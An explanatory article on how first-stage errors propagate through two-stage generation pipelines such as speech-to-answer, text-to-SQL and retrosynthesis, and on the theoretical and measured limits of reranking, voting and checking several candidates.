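# Error propagation in two-stage generation pipelines, and whether reranking several candidates recovers from it

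## Two-stage pipelines and the choice between one candidate and several

In a two-stage generation pipeline, one model turns an input into an intermediate output, and another model builds the final output from it. In many voice assistants, for example, a speech recogniser transcribes the user's words and a language model answers the transcript. In the simplest design, the first stage passes on only its single best guess. *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) calls this a greedy 1-best pipeline. Unless the second stage corrects wrong guesses, the whole system can be right no more often than its first stage. Keeping several guesses and choosing among them helps only if one of them is right and the system can identify it without being given the correct answer.

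People build pipelines largely because the parts already exist. Iranzo-Sánchez, Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task*, describe their entry to a public competition in translating English speech into German while the speaker is still talking. They joined two ready-made models, using the speech recogniser Whisper unchanged and training the translation model NLLB a little further. A single model that goes straight from English speech to German text would need recordings that come with translations, which are scarce and expensive, whereas transcribed speech and translated text are each abundant.

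A pipeline also produces an intermediate output, such as a transcript, that a person can read to see whether an error began there. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) makes this point about systems that fix software bugs, where a single success rate doesn't distinguish searching the wrong file from writing a bad fix in the right one. The intermediate output can also preserve details. In one example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for rap music. The pipeline had the word "rap" in its transcript and kept it, while a model working directly from the audio requested rock.

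In *A Unified View of Deep Learning for Reaction and Retrosynthesis Prediction*, a survey of machine learning in chemistry, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) write that two-stage models have the advantage of splitting a hard task into two simpler ones, but the disadvantage that each stage is a bottleneck for the whole model.

### Four pipelines

In speech systems the intermediate output is a transcript, which the second stage translates, answers or turns into a command. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, studied spoken Korean questions about a written passage. In one example, "Qing dynasty" was transcribed as "first dynasty", so the second stage received a different question. In a household example from Choi and colleagues, "Heat down" was transcribed as "Feet down", and the resulting command was to deactivate an object called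 feet.

Text-to-SQL systems turn questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard query language for databases made of tables with named columns. The first stage, called schema linking or schema selection, picks the tables and columns that a question needs, and the second stage writes the query from them. According to *NL2SQLBench* (Hou, Pei and colleagues, 2026), systems cut down the database description first because a model can take in only so much text at once, and long prompts cost more and make the output worse. Databases in Spider 2.0-Lite, a test set drawn from industrial applications, average more than 800 columns (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *AutoLink*).

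Retrosynthesis works backwards from a target molecule to the reactants that would produce it. The first stage picks the reaction centre, the bond or bonds to break, which splits the molecule into fragments called synthons. The second stage turns each synthon into a real reactant by attaching the atoms that the reaction would shed. *RETRO SYNFLOW* (2025) adopts this order partly because it resembles the way expert chemists reason.

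In software repair, the first stage takes a bug report and names the code that has to change, which may be a file, a function or a few lines. The second stage writes the patch. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the stages are split because a good location leaves far less code to consider when writing the fix.

### What a missing column does

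*RASL* (2025) includes the question "Where is Amy Firth's hometown?" about a student club's database, which has a table of members and a table of postcodes. The question comes with a note that hometown means city, county and state, and the correct query is short.

```sql
SELECT zip_code.city, zip_code.county, zip_code.state
FROM member
JOIN zip_code ON member.zip = zip_code.zip_code
WHERE member.first_name = 'Amy'
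  AND member.last_name = 'Firth';
```

It needs seven columns. The first name, last name, city, county and state columns each correspond to something in the question or the note. The other two are the postcode columns that join the tables, and they have no counterpart in either text because people who ask about a hometown don't usually mention a postcode.

Suppose the first stage leaves out `member.zip` and passes on the other six. The second stage then has a table of people and a table of places but no way to connect them. It can drop the join condition, and the query will run without an error and return every place in the table. Or it can make up a column, such as `member.hometown`, and the database will reject the query if that column doesn't exist. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) calls such an invented reference a schema hallucination.

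The remaining possibility is that the model guesses the missing names, though *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) describes a correct query from an incomplete schema as "nearly impossible". In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) hid a quarter of the column names in each table and had GPT-3.5 fill them in. They point out that a model can deduce some names from the table names and the other columns, and that the task gets much easier if the database was in its training data. With a table called `zip_code` in the prompt, for example, `zip` is a reasonable guess. But the same database links members to their degree subjects through a column called `link_to_major`, which appears in a query in *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025) and is much harder to guess. Sensible names are often wrong. For Amy Firth's question, *RASL* shows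 the columns that a model invented without the real schema, including `person.hometown_city` and `person.hometown_state`.

### One output or several

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure called decoding selects the next one.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. It is fast and always gives the same result, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it discards good sequences early because they start with a less probable token. In an example with invented numbers for the heating command, the recogniser gives "feet" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "heat" 0.4. The word "down" then has probability 0.5 after "feet" and 0.9 after "heat". Greedy decoding chooses "feet down", with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,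 and never reaches "heat down", which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Beam search is the usual way around this. At every step it extends each of the k partial sequences it has kept by every possible token, then keeps the k most probable results. With k = 2, both "feet" and "heat" survive the first word, and the search ends with "heat down" ranked above "feet down". According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of chat and creative-writing systems had largely stopped using beam search by 2026 because it does poorly on open-ended text. Speech recognition still relies on it.

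Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so k runs give k outputs, some of which may be identical. In the heating example, each run yields "heat down" with probability 0.36, and five runs include it at least once with probability 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 0.89. The temperature setting controls how much the outputs vary. Near zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and above one, improbable tokens become more likely. Scoring the samples and keeping the best is called best-of-N sampling, as in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025).

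Sometimes no search is necessary. A molecule has a limited number of bonds, so a model can score them all. *RETRO SYNFLOW* keeps the highest-scoring bonds above a threshold as alternative reaction centres.

The k alternative outputs, whatever method produced them, form a candidate list, or the top k. This differs from top-k sampling, which restricts each draw to the k most probable next tokens and still produces one output per run. A long candidate list may also have little variety. Novosad (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* that when a speech model is confident, the best transcripts from a beam may differ in only a few tokens, and then a list of sixteen is hardly better than a list of one.

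It also matters which stage produces the candidates. AutoLink, the text-to-SQL system of Wang and colleagues, chooses one set of columns, samples several queries from it and takes a majority vote. Many repair systems likewise write several patches for the same location. Sampling this way helps with second-stage errors, but it helps little when the first stage misses a needed column such as `member.zip`, because every query then has to guess the column's name.

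### Coverage, rerankers and the two meanings of "oracle"

Coverage is the share of inputs for which the candidate list contains a correct output. SQL researchers call it Pass@k when the candidates are finished queries, and chemists call it top-k accuracy. For column selection, Wang and colleagues use a related measure, the strict recall rate, which counts a question only if the selected set contains every column the question needs. Amy Firth's six columns out of seven would score zero. A column selector can raise its strict recall by passing on one longer set instead of several alternative sets, but the longer set puts irrelevant columns in the prompt.

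A reranker is a model or rule that scores the candidates and chooses one without seeing the answer key. Its selection accuracy is how often it picks a correct candidate when the list contains one. Multiplying coverage by selection accuracy gives the share of all inputs for which the reranker picks a correct candidate.

Researchers use the word "oracle" for two different experiments. One is gold substitution, in which they replace the first stage's output with the known correct output before running the second stage. In Jung and Choi's "Oracle" condition, for example, the language model receives the original text of the question, as if the recogniser had made no mistakes. Choi and colleagues' oracle-text setting and Al Awad and Ivanov's "gold" file hints, which come from the benchmark's reference fixes, are also gold substitution.

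Oracle selection uses the answer key to pick the best of the first stage's existing candidates, so it can't be deployed. *Beyond Recognition* (2026), on reading Arabic manuscripts, states that its oracle serves only to diagnose whether a good candidate was available. The oracle's result is the upper limit for any reranker choosing from the same candidates. Gold substitution estimates how much a perfect first stage would improve the output, but a reranker may not be able to achieve all of that improvement because the correct first-stage output may not be among the candidates.

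The oracle gap is the difference in quality between the greedy output and oracle selection. For transcripts, researchers usually express it in word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Coverage is coarser, since a fifty-word transcript with one wrong word counts as a miss. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) divides the error that a method removes by the oracle gap. A reranker can score at most 1 on this measure, but a corrector, which writes a new transcript from the candidates instead of choosing one, can score higher because it may produce words that appear in none of them.

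The exception to this rule is a rescue, in which the final output is right although the intermediate output was wrong. A lucky guess of `member.zip` would be one. Jung and Choi's passage is about the Qing calendar, so a model that receives the question about the "first dynasty" might still give the right answer from context. How much rescue is possible depends on how strictly the first stage limits the second. In Al Awad and Ivanov's set-up, the file names are strong hints but the repair agent can open other files, whereas a query writer given a cut-down column list can't look up the missing columns. It also depends on how the intermediate output is marked, since a transcript that lacks a comma is wrong under a strict comparison but does no harm.

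### What each kind of study can show

Theoretical analyses derive a pipeline's overall performance from a given coverage and selection accuracy, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions, especially any assumption that the second stage never recovers from a first-stage error. Experiments that alter the first stage's output come closest to showing cause, because the second stage stays fixed. Experimenters can substitute the gold output or deliberately corrupt it, as in *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* (2026), which replaces the atoms of the true reaction centre with random ones at a chosen rate. However, random atoms differ from a trained predictor's mistakes, and the simulation also used the exact number of centre atoms, which a real pipeline does not have. Breakdowns of ordinary runs cover real mistakes; *BLAgent* (2026), for example, sorts failed repairs by whether the file, function,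 line or patch itself was wrong. These counts can overstate what a better first stage would fix, because a second stage that received the wrong file might also have failed with the right one. Measurements of candidate lists give an upper limit for rerankers but do not show that any reranker gets near it. Trials of remedies measure the gain itself, whether the remedy is to rerank the list, run the second stage on several candidates, or let the second stage correct or bypass the first. A fair trial gives the baseline the same amount of compute, because a pipeline that runs its second stage five times uses about five times as much compute on that stage.

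## What theory says about the ceiling and about reranking

A pipeline's final accuracy depends on three quantities. The first-stage accuracy, c, is the share of inputs for which the first stage produces a right intermediate output. The second stage succeeds at one rate, a₁, when it receives a right intermediate output, and at another, usually lower rate, a₀, when it receives a wrong one. Every input falls into one case or the other, so the final accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each case is:

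final accuracy = c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀

The second term is the contribution of rescues. The equation is an identity, so it holds exactly for any set of inputs on which all three numbers have been measured.

Without rescues, a₀ is zero and the final accuracy is c·a₁, which can't exceed c. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a version of this for chains of any length. When a chain succeeds only if every stage does, its reliability is at most that of its weakest stage, and at least one minus the sum of the stages' error rates. Two stages with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80 therefore have a combined reliability between 0.50 and 0.70, and exactly 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 if their errors are independent.

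Suppose the second stage sometimes recovers from a first-stage error, with c = 0.70, a₁ = 0.80 and a₀ = 0.20. Suppose also that the first stage's top five candidates include a right one for 90% of inputs, and that a reranker picks a right one in 85% of those cases.

| What the second stage receives | Share that is right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62 |
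| Reranker's choice from five | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 | 0.765 × 0.80 + 0.235 × 0.20 ≈ 0.66 |
| Oracle selection from five | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74 |
| Gold substitution | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Each extra point of first-stage accuracy adds a₁ − a₀ = 0.6 points to the final accuracy. Even with a perfect first stage, second-stage mistakes leave an error of 0.20. Gold substitution is 18 points more accurate than the greedy pipeline. The best possible choice from five candidates recovers 12 of those points, and this fairly good reranker recovers 4.

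The balance can be very different in a real system. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) reports counts for a pipeline that finds an object in an image of a dashboard. The first stage draws a box around a region, and the second looks for the object inside it. The first stage was right on 376 of 414 images. The whole pipeline succeeded on 226 of those 376, and on 14 of the 38 images where the first stage was wrong. So c is 0.91, a₁ is 0.60, a₀ is 0.37 and the final accuracy is 0.58. If a₁ stayed the same, a perfect first stage would raise the final accuracy only to 0.60, so reranking the boxes could improve it very little.

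Those counts also depend on how the researchers define a correct intermediate output. They counted a box as wrong if it overlapped too little with the reference box. In 12 of the 14 rescues, the "wrong" box still contained the object, so the second stage had the input it needed. A looser definition would move these cases into the first group and lower a₀ without changing the pipeline's behaviour.

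The condition "if a₁ stayed the same" may not hold, because the first stage tends to fail on difficult inputs, and the second stage may also fail more often on those inputs, even with a right intermediate output. Suppose that in the worked example the second stage succeeds on only 60% of the inputs that oracle selection recovers, instead of 80%. The oracle figure falls from 0.74 to 0.56 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.70. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) describes a similar problem in using success rates from one sample of arithmetic problems to predict results on another. A single pooled rate could mislead when the mix of simple and complex problems changed, and using a separate rate for each level of complexity reduced the average prediction error. The formula is still exact in such cases, but the values that go into it change.

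### When a reranker beats the greedy output

As long as a₁ is greater than a₀, a reranker helps if it passes on a right intermediate output more often than greedy decoding does. It does so at a rate of coverage times selection accuracy, so the condition is coverage × selection accuracy > c, or

selection accuracy > c / coverage

In the example, the threshold is 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. A reranker with a selection accuracy of 0.75 passes on a correct intermediate output for only 67.5% of inputs, which lowers the final accuracy from 0.62 to 0.605.

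The threshold is high because a reranker that always returns the greedy output already meets it. If the greedy output is in the list, this reranker is right on 70 of the 90 inputs in every hundred for which the list has a right candidate. A useful reranker has to do better, and the threshold rises with first-stage accuracy. With a first-stage accuracy of 0.95 and coverage of 0.98, selection accuracy has to exceed 0.97.

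Reitich gets the same result in another form for any added model call. If the starting accuracy is p, the call helps only if the share of wrong outputs it corrects is more than p / (1 − p) times the share of right outputs it corrupts. That multiplier is about 2.3 at a starting accuracy of 0.70, 3 at 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. In one of his experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading worked solutions by another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852.

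*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) derives separate limits on the gain and the loss for a system that may replace its default answer with another candidate, as a reranker does. The gain is at most the share of inputs where the default is wrong and some candidate is right. The loss is at most the share where the default is right and the candidates disagree. In the worked example, the limit on the gain is 20 points, and the limit on the loss could be as high as 70.

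This makes the default output evidence, and a reranker needs stronger evidence to overrule it. Agrawal and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong that evidence must be. Their default is the majority among four answers to a mathematics question, and a checking model then judges whether the solutions are sound. On a development set of school-level word problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5 to 1), while an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.11 to 1). To justify choosing the one-vote answer over the three-vote answer, the checker's approval must be about 32 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one.

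When the small models checked their own answers, that ratio was 1.6, too low to justify overruling any majority. With a much larger model as the checker, it was 47.5. Consistent with these ratios, self-checking lowered accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.3 points, and the larger checker raised it by 3.5 to 5.9 points. The candidates here were finished answers, but the rule also applies to transcripts or sets of columns if the first stage's confidence in each candidate reliably indicates how often it is right.

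### Why reordering a list can't beat its coverage

A reranker that must return one of the candidates it receives can be right on an input only if that input's list contains a right candidate. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the list's coverage, which is the share of inputs whose lists contain a right candidate. An oracle that picks a right candidate whenever there is one reaches this ceiling.

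*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) states this bound for generated answers and notes that it doesn't assume the candidates are independent. It holds even if they are near-copies of one another, and however good the reranker is. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound for systems that pick relevant past conversations to show a chatbot. Its reranker picks m conversations from a list of k, so the short list can't contain more of the relevant conversations than the long one.

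Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, extends the bound to scores that depend on position. He studies shopping and film recommendations, where one system retrieves 100 items for a user and a second system reorders them. The score, NDCG@10, gives credit for a relevant item according to its rank. If each user has only one relevant item, the score is 1 when that item comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it comes below tenth. Credit never increases further down the list, so no reordering can score higher than one that puts every relevant item at the top. With one relevant item per user, the score of that order equals the share of users whose item is among the 100 retrieved.

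For Amazon films, the retriever's list of 100 included the relevant item for 2.95% of users, so no reranker of those lists can average an NDCG@10 above 0.0295. Some earlier evaluations had inserted the relevant item into the list by hand. When Wang did the same, a small language model scored 0.104, more than three times that limit. With the real lists, the same model scored 0.0067.

The bound also depends on how much of the list the reranker receives. Wang's prompts gave the language models only the first 30 of the 100 items, and those included the relevant film for 1.11% of users, so the models' bound was 0.0111.

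A longer list raises the best score a reranker can reach, but it can also make the right item harder to pick. When Wang lengthened the list from 10 beauty products to 200, the share of users whose item was on it grew from 0.8% to 12.9%, but the reranker's score fell from 0.0044 to 0.0023. The retriever's original order scored 0.0051. No list length beat that baseline, though the differences from it were not statistically significant, since the test had only 500 users and most of them scored zero under every method.

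In a two-stage pipeline, the bound limits the share of correct intermediate outputs, so final accuracy can be higher than coverage if the second stage often produces correct final outputs from incorrect intermediate ones. A second kind of oracle picks whichever candidate leads to a correct final output. It can do better than an oracle that selects by first-stage correctness, because a slightly wrong transcript may still lead to the right answer. Similarly, a reranker can raise final accuracy without choosing correct candidates more often, if it replaces harmful mistakes with harmless ones. The break-even rule above does not account for this gain because it treats all incorrect intermediate outputs alike.

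Getting past the bound requires candidates that are not in the original list. *LLM-as-an-Improver* uses the checker's comments to write new candidates, and Wang suggests models that generate an item's name directly instead of choosing from a retrieved list.

### The reranking laws

The closed-list bound takes coverage as given. Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, study how the error changes as the list grows. They compare the generator to a noisy line and the reranker to the receiver, who is more likely to get at least one clean copy of a message if it is sent several times.

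Suppose each candidate is unacceptable with probability ε, independently of the others. A perfect reranker fails only if all N candidates are unacceptable, which happens with probability ε^N. A reranker that picks at random fails with probability ε, the same as generating only one candidate. With ε = 0.3 and five candidates, the perfect reranker's error is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002.

For an imperfect reranker they use the Mallows model, a standard way of describing noisy rankings. It starts from the true order, with all acceptable candidates above all unacceptable ones. Each swap of neighbours that separates a ranking from the true order multiplies its probability by q = e^−λ. The reranker is almost perfect when q is near 0 and random when q = 1. The chance that it puts the j-th best candidate first is proportional to q^(j−1). With five candidates and q = 0.5, the chances from best to worst are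 about 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%.

If K of the N candidates are unacceptable, they occupy the last K places in the true order. Adding up the chances for those places gives

(q^(N−K) − q^N) / (1 − q^N)

K varies from input to input, so the next step is to average q^(N−K) over its possible values. Each acceptable candidate contributes a factor of q and each unacceptable one a factor of 1, so one candidate contributes q(1 − ε) + ε on average. The candidates are independent, so these averages multiply, and the error is

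((q(1 − ε) + ε)^N − q^N) / (1 − q^N)

With ε = 0.3, N = 5 and q = 0.5, the inner term is 0.65. The error is (0.116 − 0.031) / 0.969, or about 0.09, which is much lower than 0.3 but about 36 times the perfect reranker's error. With this error, a₁ = 0.80 and a₀ = 0.20, the accuracy formula gives a final accuracy of about 0.75.

With the imperfect reranker, each candidate added to a long list multiplies the error by about 0.65, compared with 0.3 for a perfect reranker. Farinhas and colleagues describe the imperfect reranker as equivalent, as the list grows, to a perfect one working with a worse generator. Getting the error below 1% takes four candidates with the perfect reranker and eleven with the imperfect one.

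Farinhas and colleagues give an example of a reranker that does better than chance but whose error does not approach zero as candidates are added. Its chance of choosing a candidate falls linearly with the candidate's true rank, so with five candidates the chances are in the ratio 5 : 4 : 3 : 2 : 1. With ε = 0.3, its error is 0.16 at five candidates and 0.094 at a hundred, and it never falls below ε² = 0.09. This is because the reranker spreads its choices over the whole list. About 30% of the candidates in a long list are unacceptable, and the reranker picks one of them about 9% of the time. A Mallows reranker concentrates on the first few places in the true order, which in a long list almost certainly hold acceptable candidates.

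### Candidates that fail together

Real candidates are not independent. Five transcripts of the same mumbled sentence come from one model and one recording, so if one is wrong, the others probably are too. Farinhas and colleagues model this by letting the error probability vary between inputs according to a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. Candidates are still independent given the input's error probability, but their errors are correlated overall because some inputs are easy and others very hard.

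With a perfect reranker, the average error then falls as a power of N instead of exponentially. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and the error is roughly proportional to N^−β for long lists. If the average error is again 0.3, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, five candidates leave an error of about 0.106, compared with 0.002 under independence. Fifty candidates leave about 0.02. These parameters also fit the worked example much better. At a first-stage accuracy of 0.70, they give coverage of 0.894 with five candidates, close to the assumed 0.90, whereas independence gives 0.998.

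To test the laws, Farinhas and colleagues sampled 200 programs for each problem in a set of Python exercises and 50 translations of each sentence in a set of texts about COVID-19. They fitted the curves to part of the data and compared them with the rest. The fitted β was 0.309 for programs and 0.46 for translations. At these values, once there are many candidates, halving the error of a perfect reranker takes about nine times as many programs or four and a half times as many translations.

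The curves fitted reasonably well but not exactly, and the paper acknowledges that there is no simple way to tell in advance whether a given reranker follows the Mallows model or a similar one with heavier tails. The translation results also depend on an automatic quality score, which determined both which translations counted as unacceptable and which one the oracle picked.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the same slow decline to differences between problems. On any single mathematics problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate over all problems follows a power law because a few problems with tiny success rates account for most of the remaining failures.

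Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the independence formula can overestimate coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Using the measured rate for each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

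Farinhas and colleagues prove that the error vanishes as the list grows, even when candidates are dependent, but their proof excludes the case where every candidate is certain to be wrong on some group of inputs. Suppose the first stage is always right on 70% of inputs and always wrong on the rest. Its average error is 0.3, as before, and reranking a list of any length leaves the error at 0.3.

A second model can help with those inputs if it has different weaknesses. Iyengar proves that replacing a small part of one model's samples with another's raises coverage only if the second model does better on the problems the first still fails. In his data, the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, which leaves limited room for improvement from mixing them.

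Beam search and exact enumeration violate the model's assumptions in another way, because their candidates are all different. In Farinhas and colleagues' setting, a longer list usually holds several acceptable candidates, and a reranker succeeds by choosing any of them. But five different reaction centres for a molecule may include only one that matches the known reaction. If that one is at the top of the true order, the Mallows reranker with q = 0.5 picks it 52% of the time, far below the break-even selection accuracy of 0.78. The same reranker had an error of only 0.09 on independent samples, so a reranker's quality in one setting is a poor guide to its quality in another.

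### Checkers with a fixed error rate

Many rerankers don't compare candidates with one another. They test each one separately, as a unit test does for a program, and the system picks one that passes. Iyengar derives the success rate of such a system. Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, τ the chance that the checker accepts a right candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A share a = τp of all candidates is both right and accepted, and a share s = τp + f(1 − p) is accepted in total. If the system chooses at random among accepted candidates and fails when there are none, its success rate with N independent candidates is

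(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The success rate is the share of accepted candidates that are right, a/s, times the chance that at least one of N candidates passes the checker. Only the second factor depends on N, and it approaches 1 as N grows. If the first stage is right with probability p = 0.70, and the checker accepts right candidates with probability τ = 0.90 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.20, then a candidate is both right and accepted with probability a = 0.63, and accepted with probability s = 0.69. The success rate is 0.63 with one candidate and 0.91 with five, and it can't exceed 0.913 with any number of candidates.

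The same limit applies if the system generates candidates one at a time and stops at the first that passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove that more retries make it more likely that a candidate passes, but don't make an accepted result more reliable. In the example, 8.7% of accepted intermediate outputs are wrong whether the system allows one attempt or a hundred.

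*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how much a checker's mistakes lower the success rate when it chooses among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. A perfect checker found a right answer for 77.2% of the problems. The rate fell to 53.1% with 10% of the checker's verdicts flipped, and to 28.7% with 30% flipped. A majority vote, which needs no checker, reached 45.5%, and a single answer was right 20.9% of the time.

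Asking several checkers, or the same one several times, doesn't always help. Iyengar shows that a majority vote among checkers lowers the limit when it raises the acceptance of wrong candidates by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. For example, if voting raises τ from 0.80 to 0.90 and f from 0.30 to 0.40, it multiplies τ by 1.13 and f by 1.33, so a larger share of the accepted candidates is wrong. This happens when a wrong candidate is plausible enough to fool most checkers. Adding judges lowered the limit on one mathematics benchmark, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

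A check between the stages has one clear advantage over rerunning the whole pipeline: it can save a correct intermediate output that a rerun would discard when the second stage fails. Liu and colleagues compare solving two subproblems together in each attempt with solving them separately and keeping the correct answers. If the success rates are 0.70 and 0.80, errors are independent, and the check is perfect, at least one of two complete attempts gets both subproblems right with probability 1 − 0.44², or about 0.81. Two separate attempts at each subproblem solve both with probability 0.91 × 0.96, or about 0.87. An imperfect check may also save an incorrect output.

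### Choosing an answer without choosing an intermediate output

So far the system has had to choose one intermediate output before the second stage runs. That choice can go wrong even when every probability in the pipeline is accurate, because several intermediate outputs may lead to the same final answer.

Suppose someone asks a voice assistant when the Qing dynasty ended, and the recogniser hears "first" for "Qing", a mistake that Jung and Choi observed. The table below gives invented probabilities for the recogniser's three candidate transcripts. The last two columns give the chance that the language model produces each answer from each transcript, and the remaining probability goes to other answers.

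| Transcript | Probability | Answer "1912" | Answer "about 1600 BC" |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the first dynasty end? | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| When did the Qing dynasty end? | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0 |
| When did the Ching dynasty end? | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 |

The greedy pipeline passes on the most probable transcript, "first dynasty", and answers "about 1600 BC", the traditional date for the end of China's first dynasty, the Xia. Choosing the most probable combination of transcript and answer doesn't help, because "first dynasty" with 1600 BC has probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the next most probable combination, "Qing dynasty" with 1912, has 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315.

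Summing each answer's probability over all three transcripts changes the result. The answer 1912 gets 0.04 + 0.315 + 0.20 = 0.555, and 1600 BC gets 0.36. The recogniser had split the probability of the right question between two spellings, and the sum combines the two shares. In general, the probability of a final answer is the sum, over all intermediate outputs, of the intermediate output's probability times the probability of the answer given that output. Finkel, Manning and Ng proposed approximating this sum by repeatedly sampling a transcript according to its probability and generating an answer from it, then returning the most common answer.

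Summing needs no reranker, but it takes several runs of the second stage and depends on the first stage's probabilities. If the recogniser gave "first dynasty" a probability of 0.70 and halved the other two, 1912 would get about 0.33 and 1600 BC would get 0.63. More sampling would not then correct the answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes this as a general limit on voting, which succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, whereas coverage requires only that the model can produce it. On one mathematics benchmark, Iyengar found that a majority vote stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%.

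High probability is also a weak sign of correctness. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared the probability a model gave each sampled answer with whether that answer was right. Most of the correlations within a set of samples were small, and they were consistently positive on only one benchmark, MATH500. Summing returns the answer to which the whole pipeline assigns the highest probability, so its accuracy is limited by how well those probabilities track correctness.

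## Experiments that correct or corrupt the first stage's output

Ordinary runs can give misleading values for a₁ and a₀, the second stage's success rates after a right and a wrong intermediate output, because the first stage tends to fail on hard inputs. Researchers avoid this problem by replacing the intermediate output with the gold output or deliberately corrupting it, while keeping the second stage unchanged.

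Gold substitution covers only the case where the first stage is always right. Corrupting different shares of the correct outputs gives a curve of final accuracy against first-stage accuracy. The curve would be a straight line from a₀ to a₁ if every right intermediate output were equally useful and every wrong one equally harmful. It also shows how inaccurate the first stage can be before the system would do better without it.

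### Retrosynthesis with true, predicted and random reaction centres

*Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* reports both experiments on one system. The first stage is a small network that scores how likely each atom of the target molecule is to belong to the reaction centre. The second stage, RetroDiT, generates the reactants from a list of the molecule's atoms, which the system orders with a reaction-centre atom first and the others after it, roughly by distance. In training, the first atom was always a true reaction-centre atom, so RetroDiT learned to make its changes near the start of the list. It can still change any atom, so the first stage's output strongly guides the changes but doesn't restrict them.

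For each molecule the system generates 100 sets of reactants, starting each time from one of the highest-scoring atoms, and ranks the sets by how often they occur. Top-1 accuracy is the share of molecules whose most frequent set exactly matches the patent record. USPTO-50k contains about 50,000 reactions from US patents, and USPTO-Full about a million.

| Reaction centres | Top-1 accuracy, USPTO-50k | Top-1 accuracy, USPTO-Full |
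|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the first stage | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| True | 71.1% | 63.4% |

In the paper's results, replacing predicted centres with true ones removes only about a quarter of the errors on either dataset (9.9 of 38.8 points on USPTO-50k and 12.1 of 48.7 on USPTO-Full), although the paper calls the centre predictor the primary bottleneck. The gain also depends on the type of reaction. With true centres, accuracy rises from 40.0% to 53.7% in one of the ten standard classes but stays at 80% in another.

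In the corruption experiment, the researchers replaced true centre atoms with random ones at a chosen rate and used the same trained RetroDiT throughout.

| Centre atoms that are correct | Top-1 accuracy, USPTO-50k | Top-1 accuracy, USPTO-Full |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| 90% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| 30% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 30.7% |

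(The top row differs a little from the earlier table because the USPTO-50k figure averages five runs and the USPTO-Full figure comes from a smaller model.)

On USPTO-50k, raising the share of correct first-stage outputs from 10% to 50% adds 35 points to final accuracy, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds only 13. At 50%, the measured accuracy is 57.5%, compared with the roughly 44% that a straight line between the 10% and 100% results would give.

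A likely reason is that a reaction centre often has several atoms and the system generates from all of them. If a molecule has three centre atoms and each independently has an even chance of being wrong, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Runs that start from wrong atoms probably scatter over many reactants, while those that start from the right one tend to produce the same ones, so the right answer can still be the most frequent. In effect, this pipeline already runs its second stage on several candidates, so it tolerates first-stage errors better than one that passes on a single guess.

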